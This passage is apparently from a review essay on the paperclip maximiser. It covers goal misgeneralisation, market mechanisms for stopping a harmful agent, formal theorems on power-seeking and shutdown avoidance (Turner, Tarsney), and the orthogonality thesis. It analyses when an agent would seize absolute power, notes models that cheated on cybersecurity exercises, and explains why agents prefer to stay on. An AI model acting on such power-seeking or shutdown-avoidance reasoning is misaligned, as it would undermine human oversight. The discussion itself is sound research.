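If training doesn't make reward an agent's goal, it may give the agent another goal that nobody chose. Thorstad describes an agent that learned to open chests with keys. When researchers put it somewhere with many keys, it collected keys and ignored the chests. Another agent learned to harvest trees as fast as possible where they were plentiful, then destroyed the forest in a different environment. As far as anyone can tell, neither agent had reward itself as a goal, but each acted as if it had a goal its designers hadn't intended.

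Thorstad doubts that such mistakes would grow with intelligence. The systems that made them were very simple, whereas a language model has learned from writing on nearly every subject and can explain why collecting keys would be a mistake. He asked GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and it suggested sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused on moral grounds.

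This is good evidence that the model understood what people would want, but weaker evidence about what it would do, because the models that cheated on cybersecurity exercises after a warning could presumably also have explained why cheating was wrong. Thorstad is more convincing when he says that no known case of a goal going astray comes close to the kind that would threaten humanity.

Armstrong points out that if designers can miss their target, their machines might end up with a wider range of goals than they intended. So even if a superintelligent machine would not keep the goal its designers gave it, as some people argue, that may not be a reason to expect a better one. Yudkowsky says he had something close to this in mind when he first wrote about paperclips.

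### Whether other agents would stop it

In the original story, the paperclip maximiser has no serious opponents. Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper (2025), in *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning*, argue that two things could halt its production if it operated among other powerful agents. The environment would give it smaller and smaller rewards for further paperclips, and the damage it caused would give everyone else more and more reason to stop it.

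They propose a market to turn these forces into a decision. Each agent declares how much it values each option, and the market chooses the option with the highest total. It then charges each agent for the value the others lose because that agent takes part. Economists call this a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves mechanism, in which no agent can gain by lying about its values.

Suppose running the factory for another year is worth $10 million to the machine, while stopping it is worth $3 million to one neighbouring town and $4 million to another. The factory keeps running, and the machine pays $7 million for the harm. A few years later, another year is worth only $6 million to the machine, but the towns now value stopping the factory at $5 million and $4 million. The factory stops, because the towns' combined $9 million exceeds the machine's $6 million.

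The fall from 10 to 6 probably would not occur with a true paperclip maximiser. Ng and colleagues assume that the environment sets the agent's reward and that the reward diminishes. The maximiser's utility is linear in paperclips, so its interest in another year would not fade. The market could stop the maximiser only if the harm to others grew large enough or the maximiser ran out of money to pay for that harm.

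Ng and colleagues explicitly assume that the agents are on a "more-or-less level playing field", where each has to take the others' welfare into account. If a single superintelligent agent dominates, whether by design, by accident or because the rich get richer, production will stop only when that agent wants it to. Ng and colleagues also acknowledge that nobody could impose their market on powerful agents outside platforms built for the purpose.

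The balance of power also affects how many traps the machine would meet. Among equals, it would have to deal with traders, forgers and blackmailers who have something to bargain with. If it were far more powerful than every rival, it would have little to fear from them, but it could still build a successor that didn't share its goal or chase a tiny chance of an enormous number of paperclips.

### How strongly goals favour power

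Much of the fear about the paperclip maximiser comes from the claim that it would seek power, as would agents with very different goals. Thorstad thinks that people who make this claim often run three statements together:

- Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of agents are likely to pursue power.
- They are likely to pursue it so far that humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

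The first claim is about goals, and the second is about agents, which usually have several goals. Only the third claim supports a prediction of catastrophe, and it is much stronger than the other two. Most people want some money, for example, but few want to rule the world.

Turner and colleagues tried to formalise the case for power-seeking in 2021. In a simplified version of their model, a patient agent can either shut down for good or enter a room with three states and stay in whichever it likes best. Across all the ways of assigning four different rewards to shutdown and the three states, shutdown gets the highest reward only a quarter of the time, so three-quarters of the possible goals favour staying on. Turner and colleagues proved more generally that keeping more options open is best for most ways of assigning rewards.

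Thorstad replies with an imaginary "Dreamland". Suppose that designers replace shutdown with 12 harmless states that the agent can move between but never leave, in which it only counts sheep. One of these 12 comes first in 80% of the ways of ranking the 15 resulting states by reward. By the same reasoning, most agents would choose to count sheep forever. If so, designers have an easy way to make AI safe. If instead an intelligent agent would see that the 12 states are much the same, then we can learn little about its attitude to shutdown by counting states.

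He also objects to treating every assignment of rewards as one an agent could easily have had. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping those two values gives another possible set of preferences, but he was never likely to have it. Training doesn't shuffle an agent's values at random either, and the theorem doesn't cover how agents learn them.

Gallow found that keeping options open is a more widely shared aim than seeking power. According to Thorstad, Gallow argues that taking power from people might close off options, because it would leave fewer agents to interact with. Gallow also warns against making the claim true by definition. If "power" just means being able to achieve one's ends without giving anything up, then every agent has a use for it.

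Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, set out to find what is right in the idea. He measures an agent's power by the range of gambles over final outcomes that it can choose between. He then considers an agent that maximises expected utility but whose utility function is drawn at random. The draw favours no outcome in advance, rules out no pattern of preferences and never produces an agent that is indifferent to everything. He proves several results about its choice between two positions:

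- If the first position offers every gamble that the second does and some others, the agent is more likely to choose the first, though not certain to.
- If the first position extends the range of the second in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1. Extra money or computing power might have roughly this effect, by raising the chance of success at any goal.
- If the first position extends the range in every direction only after some of the outcomes swap places, the agent is still more likely to choose it, but again not certain to.

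The first result helps explain why an agent would usually prefer to survive. If somebody switches it off, the only gamble left is whatever happens without it. If it survives, it can get roughly the same gamble by doing nothing, or choose a different one.

Tarsney also proves that no ranking of positions by power can predict the choices of such agents in every case. Suppose a factory will make one of four products: paperclips, staples, pins or nails. In position A, the agent can rule out one product, and the other three are then equally likely. In position B, it can raise the chance of one product to a half, leaving a one-in-six chance of each of the others.

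| Agent | Expected utility in A | Expected utility in B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes every product except one | 1 | 5/6 | A |
| Likes only one product | 1/3 | 1/2 | B |

An agent that is easy to please wants the power to prevent the worst outcome, while one that is hard to please wants the power to bring about the best. To judge which position an unknown agent is more likely to choose, we need to know how common each type is. Most real choices remove some options and add others, so Tarsney thinks that the general tendency towards power may often be of very little use for predicting what an agent will do.

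The exception is absolute or nearly absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. No other position could offer an agent much more, so such power would tempt most agents that maximise expected utility, unless they already have very good prospects or would sacrifice too much in the attempt.

Suppose that an agent values absolute power at 1, a failed attempt to seize it at 0 and its present prospects at *s*. It should make the attempt if its chance of success is greater than *s*. An agent that is content with its prospects, with *s* at 0.9, needs a better than 90% chance. For the paperclip maximiser, *s* is always close to zero, because even a million paperclips are worth almost nothing beside the number it could make from a galaxy. It would therefore make the attempt even if its chance of success were very small, which makes it an unusually alarming example,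 even among agents with strange goals.

Tarsney's results don't show that an agent's power must come at other people's expense. If friends ordering a pizza would each go along with any suggestion, each has complete power over the toppings. Conflict arises when agents want different things and won't give way. He also doesn't claim that the goals of real AI systems will be anything like random. He assumes that his agents maximise expected utility, but doubts the argument that sure losses will push capable agents towards doing so.

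### What the thought experiment is good for

Armstrong says the orthogonality thesis is useful to AI designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals, so they have to work carefully to give a machine the goals they want. An idealised agent is enough to support that warning, because a single example of a highly intelligent agent with bad goals shows that there is no such guarantee.

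The thought experiment can't show how likely a paperclip maximiser is. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticises some writers for arguing that a hostile AI is possible and then treating that as support for the claim that one is probable. Designers use particular methods to aim for a small group of goals, rather than picking at random from all possible goals, and they may miss. Estimating the chance of anything like a paperclip maximiser would require studying those methods and how they fail.

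One would also need to know what goal an agent might end up with if its goal changed over time. Armstrong suggested to Häggström that the orthogonality thesis, on which almost any goal could be stable, and the strongest form of moral realism, on which only one is, are two extremes. In between, there might be a limited number of stable goals, and agents that start with a goal close to one of them would move towards it. Designers would then need to find out which starting goals lead to a stable goal that people could live with.

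The same limit applies to what we can learn about traps from the maximiser. It refuses them because it has a fixed goal about the world and a consistent way of choosing. The agent that ran Anthropic's shop may have had neither, and no one could have used a proof about the maximiser to predict what that agent would give away next.
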